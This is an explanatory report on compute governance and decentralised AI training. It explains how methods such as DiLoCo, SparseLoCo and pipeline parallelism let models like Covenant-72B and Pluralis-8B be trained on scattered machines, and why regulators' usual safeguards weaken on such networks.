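# Enforcing AI safeguards on distributed and peer-to-peer computing networks

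## What is compute governance, and what changes when the computers are scattered?

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence through the chips that supply its processing power, or "compute". A government that controls who can get AI chips, or knows who has them, has some influence over which AI systems people can build and use. The idea developed around the fact that the most capable models come from very large data centres, each with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers now train and run models on computers that belong to many separate owners and exchange data over the ordinary internet. Safeguards designed for data centres work poorly on these networks because most of them rely on a company to apply them, and there may be no company in charge of the network.

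### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights, and training is the process that sets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes, using a very large body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model to calculate an output from an input, such as a question. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, and copying them costs almost nothing. If the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight.

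Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one basic arithmetic operation on two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip can do about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds), and a thousand chips could do about 1.9 × 10²³.

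Laws use both quantities as compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute or cluster sizes above which legal duties apply. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one threshold for the total compute used to train a model and another for the speed of a group of linked chips, whatever the owner did with them. Heim and Koessler defend the training threshold only as a first filter. Training compute tracks capability fairly well, a developer can estimate it before the run begins, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it. But it is a crude proxy for danger, so they would use it to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, and use closer tests to choose protective measures.

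The filter also applies only to training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European, American and British regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, although developers now gain considerable capability by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

Training and inference leave very different traces because a large training run is one enormous job, while inference is many small ones. Inference jobs together use most of the world's AI compute, but a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips, as estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). That paper is also the standard statement of the case for governing chips.

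### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things an AI developer needs. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and skill is hard to measure. Compute is physical, and they credit it with four useful properties. It is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Detectability means that a large AI site is hard to hide. It draws as much power as a town and needs rows of cooling equipment, usually outdoors. The research group Epoch AI regularly assesses such sites remotely. For *Huawei Horinger* (2026), its profile of a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia, analysts used satellite images to work out when each building came into operation, partly from the colour streaks that moving fans leave in the images. They estimated the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents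 (the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips). An authority can use the same methods to estimate a company's or a rival state's capacity without relying on what it declares. But such estimates are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its data-centre database covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%, and warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could go unnoticed and together hold a lot of compute. Satellite images also don't show who is using the chips, or for what.

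Excludability means that someone can keep others from using a chip. Unlike a paper, which two people can read at once, a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another, and whoever holds it can unplug it. This makes export controls possible. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that shipping three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

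Compute is quantifiable because chips have known speeds and can be counted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Regulators could also use such measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

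The supply chain for AI chips is unusually concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government with influence over a few firms can therefore affect the supply of chips everywhere, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment depend on this influence. A shortage of a single part can hold back a national industry. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its chip output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

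That last trend runs against the idea that large companies are losing control of compute. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their own case, which is that better training methods might let developers split a run across many smaller sites, and nothing in principle prevents people from linking gaming chips together over a network. In February 2024 they judged massively decentralised training technically infeasible. By mid-2025, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), start-ups had trained models with around 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, over typical internet connections. Those models did worse on standard tests than others of their size.

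Scattering the machines weakens some of the four properties more than others. Detectability weakens most, because there may be no conspicuous building to find. Each machine's work can still be measured, but someone has to add up the figures, and a network may have nobody who both holds the records and has a duty to report them. Excludability still holds at the point of sale but weakens afterwards, because an owner can lend a lawfully bought chip to any project. Supply-chain concentration holds up best, because the chips in volunteers' computers come from much the same factories as other chips. But Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware from compute governance entirely, to protect privacy and ordinary commerce, so their scheme would not cover a network of gaming machines.

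Some builders of these networks know about the policy argument. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes one such system, cites the four properties and then says that a decentralised training protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly".

### Distributed, decentralised, permissionless

"Scattered" can mean that many parties contribute the compute or that it sits in many places, and policy writing often conflates the two. Kryś and colleagues classify compute on both dimensions, which gives four categories, and they include an example of each where one exists.

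| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised training (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed training (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | Multi-party centralised training (no example given) | Decentralised training (Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1) |

In distributed training, a single organisation spreads one run over several distant data centres, usually because it is hard to supply enough electricity to one site. Even today's largest runs need well over 100 megawatts, and forecasters expect them to need several gigawatts by 2030. Spreading out a run makes it harder to detect and measure, but the company behind it can still be located, and it has a legal department and a great deal to lose. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to strengthen the firms that already lead.

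Decentralised training uses computers contributed by many independent owners, which raises the question of who is responsible for the model. Kryś and colleagues also define it as having no central coordinating entity, but they concede that no protocol had fully achieved this when they wrote. It seems more useful to define the term by ownership and then assess how centralised each network still is. They distinguish algorithmic centralisation, where a network routes all model updates through one server, from operational centralisation, where an organisation assigns tasks, monitors the machines and manages resources. A regulator could start with either the server or the organisation. A true peer-to-peer network has neither, and its nodes, the individual computers or small clusters that take part, coordinate directly with one another.

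Networks also differ in how they admit members. In a permissioned network, an organiser approves each participant, so there is a list of names. A permissionless network is open to anyone who meets its technical conditions. It relies on cryptographic proofs and on nodes checking each other's work, rather than on knowing who its members are. Admission is separate from ownership. If ten universities pooled their clusters under a contract, their network would be decentralised but permissioned, and an official could write to all ten. A company may still write a permissionless network's software and choose which model to train.

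### Who normally applies the safeguards

Five kinds of safeguard matter for what follows, and each depends on somebody being there to apply it.

Legal duties to test a model and report on it fall mainly on the developer. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the provider of a model above the compute threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. A regulator could reasonably treat a start-up as the developer if it designs a decentralised run, picks the data and publishes the result. Without such a start-up, the model is the work of hundreds of computer owners who each did part of the computation. None of them made the model in the ordinary sense or was responsible for testing it before release.

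Developers also build limits into the model itself, chiefly by training it to refuse dangerous requests, and whoever writes the training recipe for a network can do the same. But any participant who ends up with the full weights can retrain a private copy to remove those limits. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of released weights as irreversible and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that controls outside the model can survive this kind of tampering, but those controls are part of a platform, which a person running a private copy at home does not need.

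Monitoring how models are used falls to the model host, the company that runs the model and answers requests, and to the cloud provider that rents out the machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain that a cloud provider could secure the models, keep records, verify who its customers are and what they are running, and cut off those who break the rules. Billing data and basic technical records would probably be enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to measure the compute used. Much of the technology already exists. Ansari reviewed twenty inference-stage mechanisms and found that fifteen have a technical basis already in commercial production, but he based those ratings on major commercial providers and found that they hold only when the host cooperates. A peer-to-peer network may have no host. If some of its members rent their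 machines, each cloud provider sees only a small, ordinary customer and not the whole job.

Functions built into chips differ because there is still a responsible party, the chip maker, however scattered the chips are. A chip could in principle count its own operations, or stop working without a valid licence. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari says such metering still needs research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. He also argues that the aim should be hardware that shows signs of tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. Those signs are only useful if somebody inspects the chip. Inspectors can visit a data centre, but normally only the owner sees a chip kept at home.

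Finally, compute governance includes the power to stop a run or a deployment. A data-centre operator can switch off the machines, a cloud provider can close an account, and a model host can withdraw a model. Kryś and colleagues point out that even open-weight models remain partly subject to this control, because running them at scale still takes specialised clusters that most people cannot afford. Peer-to-peer operation could remove that control too. If one node drops out, the others reorganise and continue, and replacement nodes can get their instructions from the remaining peers. People who build decentralised AI have recognised this "no off-switch" problem, and Kryś and colleagues knew of no clear solution.

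Except for the chip functions, nearly everything on this list depends on four parties: the data-centre operator, the cloud provider, the developer and the model host. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its Second Key Update, describes how AI companies combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one can catch what another misses. This works to the extent that the safeguards fail independently. In a peer-to-peer network they can fail together, because all four parties meant to apply them may be missing.

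## How can one model be trained on many separately owned computers?

The main obstacle is bandwidth, the amount of data that a connection can carry per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that exchanging the updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years with ordinary training methods and a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). In 2026, two groups reported that they had trained models with 72 billion and 8.6 billion weights over the internet, on machines with many different owners. Their methods sent much less data, but made training less efficient and raised the equipment requirements for each participant.

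### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually spread training over many chips by data parallelism. Each node has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the training text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The node then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how to adjust that weight to improve the model's predictions of the text. The nodes average their gradients, and each makes the same adjustment to its own copy, so the copies stay identical. That completes one training step, and the next cannot begin until every node has the average.

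The gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. At 32 bits per number, a model with 671 billion weights produces about 21 trillion bits, and Epoch AI doubles that because a node must both send and receive. One exchange at 60 Mbps then takes about eight days. DeepSeek-V3 needed around 235,000 steps, so the exchanges would take about 5,000 years. To finish them in three months, the nodes would have to send about 20,000 times less data. They could instead train a much smaller model, but limiting each exchange to ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million weights.

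Data centres avoid the problem with special cabling. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that links between servers carry tens of gigabytes per second, more than a thousand times the household speed. They add that training over the internet must also cope with chips of different speeds and owners who switch off their machines without warning. With standard cluster software, a single missing node stops the whole job.

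### Synchronising rarely: DiLoCo

Nodes can avoid most network traffic by training separately and combining their results only occasionally. The idea is older than today's language models, but Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found a version that suits these models in *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication training.

A round of DiLoCo begins with every node holding the same shared weights, θ. Each node trains its own copy on its own data for H steps without communicating with the others, producing new weights θ′. It then calculates the difference θ − θ′, called the pseudo-gradient. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update the shared weights. The update also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, known as momentum, so changes in a consistent direction build up. All nodes start the next round from the new shared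 weights.

If H is 500, the nodes communicate once for every 500 times they would in ordinary training. But the copies drift apart while the nodes work alone, so averaging them doesn't produce the same model as ordinary training. Only experiments can show whether it is close enough. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model of 150 million weights normally for 24,000 steps, then continued with this method on eight nodes for 64,000 steps. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 15.02. Ordinary training with the same compute and data reached 15.30, which is slightly worse. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

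Later tests were less favourable. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on a model of 512 million weights. With eight nodes and an exchange every 50 steps, DiLoCo reached a loss (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 2.81, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. With 32 nodes, DiLoCo's loss rose to 2.93. Epoch AI, drawing on measurements by another group, estimates that going from one node to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 nodes suggests that the network would need six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result.

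The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, which the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) presents as the first globally trained language model with 10 billion weights. The run processed a trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Nodes trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent about eight minutes exchanging pseudo-gradients rounded to 8 bits per weight. At most 14 nodes took part at any time, with 112 H100 chips between them, and only approved participants could join.

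### Sending only the largest changes: SparseLoCo

DiLoCo makes exchanges rarer, but each one still contains a number for every weight. Sarfi and colleagues propose a method, SparseLoCo, that shrinks the exchange as well. A node sends only its largest changes, in a heavily rounded form, and keeps a record of what it left out so that it can send it later. One round looks like this:

```
Δ = θ − θ′
s = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ))
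e ← βe + Δ − s
θ ← θ − α × (average of s over all nodes)
```

Here θ is the shared model and θ′ is the node's copy after local training, so Δ is the same pseudo-gradient as in DiLoCo. The node keeps a record, e, of the changes it has not yet sent. It multiplies the old record by β (usually 0.95), so that older changes count slightly less, and adds the new changes. Top-k picks the k largest values in each block of weights, and Q rounds them. The result, s, is the message the node sends. In the third line, the node subtracts this message from its record and keeps the remainder for the next round. Finally, every node averages the messages and moves the shared model by that average multiplied by a step size α.

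Keeping such a record is called error feedback, and it lets a node eventually send small changes that persist over many rounds. Suppose one weight needs to change by 1 unit every round, but a change must exceed 3 units to be among the largest in its block. Without the record, the node would never send the change. With it, the unsent amount grows from 1 to 1.95, then to 2.85 and then to 3.71, so the node sends it in the fourth round.

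Surprisingly, SparseLoCo produced a better model than DiLoCo while sending much less data. With eight nodes and an exchange every 15 steps, each DiLoCo node sent 512 MB per exchange and the model reached a loss of 2.76. With SparseLoCo, each node sent 17 MB and the model reached 2.70, almost as good as ordinary training at 2.69. Sarfi and colleagues think that the record of unsent changes replaces DiLoCo's momentum, since both carry movement over from one round to the next. In support, they show that DiLoCo's loss rises to 2.87 without momentum. That explains why SparseLoCo can do without momentum, but it doesn't quite explain why SparseLoCo does better than DiLoCo. They only suggest that sending the largest changes may reduce interference between nodes. SparseLoCo also gets worse as nodes join. With 32 nodes and an exchange every 50 steps, its best loss was 2.88, not far below DiLoCo's 2.93.

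*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that shows how much data the method saves in practice. The team divided the weights into blocks of 4,096, and each node sent the 64 largest pseudo-gradient values in each block. Each value took 14 bits, with two giving its size as one of four levels and twelve giving its position in the block (2¹² = 4,096). A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, or about 0.22 bits per weight. The full pseudo-gradient would have taken 32 bits per weight, about 146 times as much. For all 72 billion weights, each node sent about 2 GB per round instead of 288 GB. The nodes also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a full gradient at every step.

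Downloads shrink less than uploads because the nodes pick different positions, so each node has to fetch everyone else's message and do the averaging itself. With 20 nodes, that means about 37 GB per round. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, after 20 minutes of training, and they assume that no node sends faster than 110 Mbps or receives faster than 500 Mbps. These figures are inconsistent, because at those speeds the upload alone would take about 143 seconds and the downloads about ten minutes. The nodes would then spend only two-thirds of their time computing, not the reported 94.5%. The participants probably had faster connections, as owners of such machines usually do. The run is therefore good evidence that SparseLoCo works between distant sites, but weak evidence that it would work over household lines.

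### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI, which employs several of SparseLoCo's inventors, organised this run and published the results in March 2026. The run was then the largest decentralised one to train a language model from scratch. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly English web text. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total was about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the total for INTELLECT-1.

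The network was permissionless, and participants registered on a blockchain called Bittensor, which also handled their rewards. A validator scored the contributions and chose up to 20 for each round. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted work and 16.9 had it accepted. At least 70 took part at some point, and others replaced those that left.

| Test (% correct) | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
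|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |

Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as K2, from the LLM360 project, and Meta's Llama 2, two open-weight models trained on ordinary clusters. It is a little ahead of them on MMLU and behind on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. By the same rule of six operations per weight per token, K2 took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP and Llama 2 about 8.4 × 10²³, so the decentralised run doesn't seem to have wasted much compute. Covenant-72B also did far better than models from earlier decentralised runs. On MMLU, INTELLECT-1 scored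 32.7 and Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model, scored 24.2, close to the 25 or so that guessing would give.

The comparison is loose, however, because the models learned from different data, and Covenant-72B had a final training phase on selected text that included instructions, mathematics and code. Nobody trained the same model on the same data in a data centre, which would have shown how the decentralised method affected performance. Sarfi and colleagues say this would have been impractical at that scale. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B shows that an open network could match what a large company did almost three years earlier.

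Anyone could join the "permissionless" training run if they owned or rented a very expensive server, but a home computer was not enough. Lidin and colleagues expected each node to have at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, so a full round used at least 160 of them. Nodes need this kind of hardware because each one holds the entire model. The weights alone take up 288 GB at 32 bits each, and the usual training algorithm, AdamW, stores two more numbers for every weight.

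Parts of the run were also centralised. Covenant AI's team chose the data and the design. They lengthened the training schedule when fewer nodes took part than planned, and reduced the step size α when progress slowed near the end. All the pseudo-gradients went through Cloudflare's cloud storage, where each node uploaded its message to its own folder for the others to download, so the nodes didn't have to connect directly to one another. During the run, a regulator looking for someone responsible could have started with at least two companies, Covenant AI and Cloudflare. Finding someone responsible would be harder afterwards, because the page that accompanies the download, 1Covenant's *Covenant-72B*, offers the finished weights to everyone under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use.

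### Splitting the model among nodes: pipeline parallelism

People with ordinary graphics cards need a different method, because even a good card has only 24 or 32 GB of memory, too little to hold a large model. A language model consists of layers that run one after another, so one node can take the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. This is called pipeline parallelism, and each group of layers is called a stage.

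A node in the first stage runs a piece of text through its layers and sends the result, a list of numbers for each token, to the next stage. Each stage does the same until the last, which compares the model's predictions with the actual text. Corrections then travel back through the stages, and each node uses them to calculate the gradient for its own layers. The nodes keep their gradients and send only the results and corrections over the internet. But they have to send these for every piece of text, so they communicate constantly, whereas a node in a DiLoCo run can go half an hour without sending anything.

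Slow links become less of an obstacle as models grow, as Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) noticed in *SWARM Parallelism*. If a layer has width d, the signal for one token consists of d numbers. The layer's weights form tables of roughly d × d numbers, and the node has to multiply each token's signal by all of them. Doubling the width therefore doubles the signal but quadruples the arithmetic, so a chip of a given speed takes longer to do its part and needs only half the bandwidth to stay busy. The paper calls this the square-cube law, because multiplying two n × n tables takes about n³ operations, while sending the result means sending n² numbers.

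Putting more layers in a stage has a similar effect, because the extra layers add arithmetic but the signal still crosses only one boundary. Avraham and colleagues calculate that the bandwidth a node needs is proportional to 1/(L × d), where L is the number of layers in its stage. Data parallelism lacks this advantage because its traffic grows with the number of weights.

The saving is per unit of computation, and a larger model needs more computation in total. It may also need more stages if the layers don't fit in the nodes' memory. With more stages, each piece of text crosses the internet more times, and each crossing adds a delay that extra bandwidth can't remove.

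Ryabinin and colleagues also found a way to handle unreliable machines. Several nodes hold copies of each stage, and each piece of text goes to whichever nodes are free, with faster nodes getting more of the work. If a node disappears, others in the same stage take over. The researchers used this system to train a model with a billion weights on cheap cloud chips over links of less than 200 Mbps.

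### Pluralis-8B

The company Pluralis Research extended this approach with a system called Agora. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, it trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. The run used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 and a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Anyone could join if they had a suitable graphics card, a download speed of at least 200 Mbps and a short enough delay to the other nodes.

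Even with the square-cube law, the signals were too large to send quickly. At a width of 5,120, a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 million bits at every boundary between stages. Sending them at 200 Mbps takes more than three seconds, while a typical node needed only about 0.28 seconds to process the passage. Avraham and colleagues therefore designed the model so that its layers can write only to a small shared part of the signal, with about 51 dimensions instead of the usual 5,120. A node sends only those 51 numbers per token, which reduces the traffic a hundredfold, and the next node can reconstruct the full signal exactly. This restriction also gives the layers less freedom. The model has 8.6 billion adjustable weights, while an unrestricted one of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

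Nodes that hold the same stage must also keep their copies of its weights in sync. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of the weights in the background while training continues, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. A new node downloads a slightly outdated copy of its stage, then receives averages for 400 steps without contributing to them. It then does trial runs on real text for another 100 steps before its work is used. Without this delay, its outdated weights would pull the other nodes' weights back toward an earlier state.

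Over the 40 days, 330 nodes from outside the company took part, at most about 60 of them at once. Pluralis counted 669 joins and 607 departures, including nodes that left and came back. Throughput stayed at about 170,000 tokens per second for most of the run. When many contributors left together, around step 40,000 of 60,000, the loss rose for a few thousand steps and then recovered. In separate tests on a smaller model, training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the nodes completed an averaging round, and sped up again after the faulty nodes left.

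Avraham and colleagues measured efficiency as the number of tokens processed per unit of the chips' combined rated speed. The network was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s with a similar model. This is impressive for such a mixed and changing set of machines, but the network was small. Including Pluralis's own machines, it had the combined rated speed of about 40 H100s, and at 63% efficiency it did the work of about 25, little more than three standard data-centre servers.

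The evidence on quality is also limited. The loss was only slightly higher than in a reference run on a cluster, which covered less than half the steps. The reference run used the same compressed signals and partial averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable nodes did little harm, but not how much compression affected quality.

Most of the nodes (55%) had consumer gaming cards, Nvidia's RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, and most of the others had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre chip. Many of the nodes were probably servers with consumer cards in them, some perhaps rented, rather than home computers. The median node had a download speed of 703 Mbps and 504 GB of main memory, and few home computers have nearly that much memory. Pluralis-8B is still the better example of what scattered consumer hardware can do, but neither run shows that a network of ordinary home computers could train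 a large model.

Pluralis also kept a large part of the work for itself. Its own machines ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the computing capacity, and four nodes in each of the five stages between. Only Pluralis's machines did the averaging, because a contributor who left midway would have spoiled the round for everyone. A single Pluralis service decided who could join. Over the whole run it admitted 208 of the 612 applicants and turned the rest away, mostly for lack of room. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", although they hope to remove that dependence later.

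The other designs have hubs for similar practical reasons. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that uneven hardware, unstable links and institutional firewalls are still unsolved at the scale that broad participation would require. Pluralis-8B suggests that the first two are manageable, at least when an organiser can turn away slow machines. The argument about firewalls is stronger, because many institutions block incoming connections and their machines therefore can't exchange data directly. Luo and colleagues solve this with a central cloud server that every participant can reach, though so far they have tested their system only on models of up to a billion weights. A network could avoid such hubs, but it would be slower and would exclude more people, so the builders have an incentive to keep them.

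### Reinforcement learning, where most nodes only write

All of these runs trained a model from scratch by having it predict text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. This stage is easier to distribute because writing solutions takes most of the computing time, and nodes can do it without exchanging gradients. Each node downloads the current weights, writes its solutions and returns them as text, which is tiny compared with a gradient.

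Downloading the weights still takes time. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 GB at 16 bits each, so downloading it at 500 Mbps takes about 17 minutes. By then the trainers may have moved on to a newer version. Epoch AI explains that developers accept this and let nodes generate text with a version that is often two to five updates old, so that nodes can keep working while they download the next one.

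Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the run as the first large-scale experiment of this kind on a permissionless network. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and the nodes that wrote solutions used four times as much compute as the nodes that trained the model. The system also discarded every group of solutions that were all equally good or bad, because they were useless for training, and this further increased the share of work spent on writing solutions.

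INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model, so the network added a last stage of training to a model that a company had already built. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. The division of labour in INTELLECT-2 still matters for oversight, because a machine that writes solutions is doing inference, even though its output is used to train a model. A cloud provider that used a customer's technical records to tell training from inference would probably misclassify most of such a network.

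## How large can these networks grow?

Decentralised training runs are still tiny next to those in the largest data centres. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It expected decentralised runs to become far larger, but not to reach the frontier this decade. The events of 2026 support its view that they won't reach the frontier, but cast some doubt on whether they will grow that much.

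### Epoch AI's forecast

The compute used in decentralised projects grew about 600,000-fold from 2020 to 2025, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would close in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

Slow connections probably wouldn't stop this growth. Rounding INTELLECT-1's updates to 4 bits instead of 8 and sending only a quarter of the numbers would cut the traffic eightfold, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so compute grows with the square of the model's size, and the larger model would take 64 times the compute. Epoch AI thinks that sending data while training continues could double the model's size again,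 quadrupling the compute. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody has tested this combination at that scale, but Covenant-72B's compression already goes further than the calculation assumes.

Supplying the chips is harder, and Epoch AI uses three comparisons to judge how many a network could attract.

One limit is the number of spare AI chips. In late 2025 the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest single data centre had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Many chips may sit idle for long periods, so in theory a network could match the largest data centre using only spare capacity. But the five companies that own most of the chips have little reason to lend them to a volunteer network. The other owners had about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and the network would need about one in fifteen of those to match the largest data centre.

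Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. At that speed, 100 days of work would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4 or Llama 3. This estimate is generous because it treats every operation as useful for training. Folding@home's volunteers could run their simulations separately, but the nodes in a training run have to keep combining their results. The peak also came early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people had an unusually good reason to donate computing time.

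Bitcoin shows how much equipment strangers will buy if a network pays them. Epoch AI valued the network's equipment at about $30 billion by multiplying its capacity by one mining company's costs. That sum would buy an AI data centre of roughly a gigawatt, which could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The comparison is only about money, since Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train models. A training network would also need a source of income, and it would have little to sell if it gave its weights away.

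From Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI infers that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute. The lower end fits the details that Lidin and colleagues give for Covenant-72B. Each node processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, so the network did about 7 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, and Folding@home's peak was about 35 times that. (Epoch AI's own figure for the network is 9 × 10¹⁷, which may reflect the chips' rated speed.)

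Epoch AI also says that the current growth could last three to six years, but this doesn't follow from its numbers. At 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Three to six years would be right for growth of fourfold a year, which is how fast the networks were gaining on the frontier. Under Epoch AI's limits, even a network as rich as Bitcoin would stop growing at this pace by late 2028. By then the frontier would be at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it kept growing fivefold a year, about 16 times what the network would have reached. The correction strengthens the conclusion that decentralised runs won't catch up this decade.

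### The cost of adding nodes

A large network also gets less out of each chip. In its sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes, Epoch AI assumes that every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, as the increase from one node to eight does. Reaching 10,000 nodes takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6. On that assumption, a 10,000-node run with Folding@home's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model no better than one trained in a data centre with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

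The measurements come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights with one, two, four and eight nodes, and compared the losses with those of ordinary training. The gap shrank steadily as the models grew. In ordinary training, they found that loss was proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of weights, and compute was proportional to N². Making up for a loss r times too high therefore takes about r²¹ times the compute.

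| Model size (weights) | Extra loss with eight nodes | Compute needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 550 million | 1.7% | 1.4 times |
| 2.4 billion | 1.1% | 1.25 times |

So a factor of 1.5 is probably too pessimistic for large models on eight nodes. Newer work supports this. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) trained a model of 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. With eight nodes, the model averaged 69.8% on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. Models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights also matched ordinary training. But test scores are noisier than loss, so a 1% difference in loss could go unnoticed.

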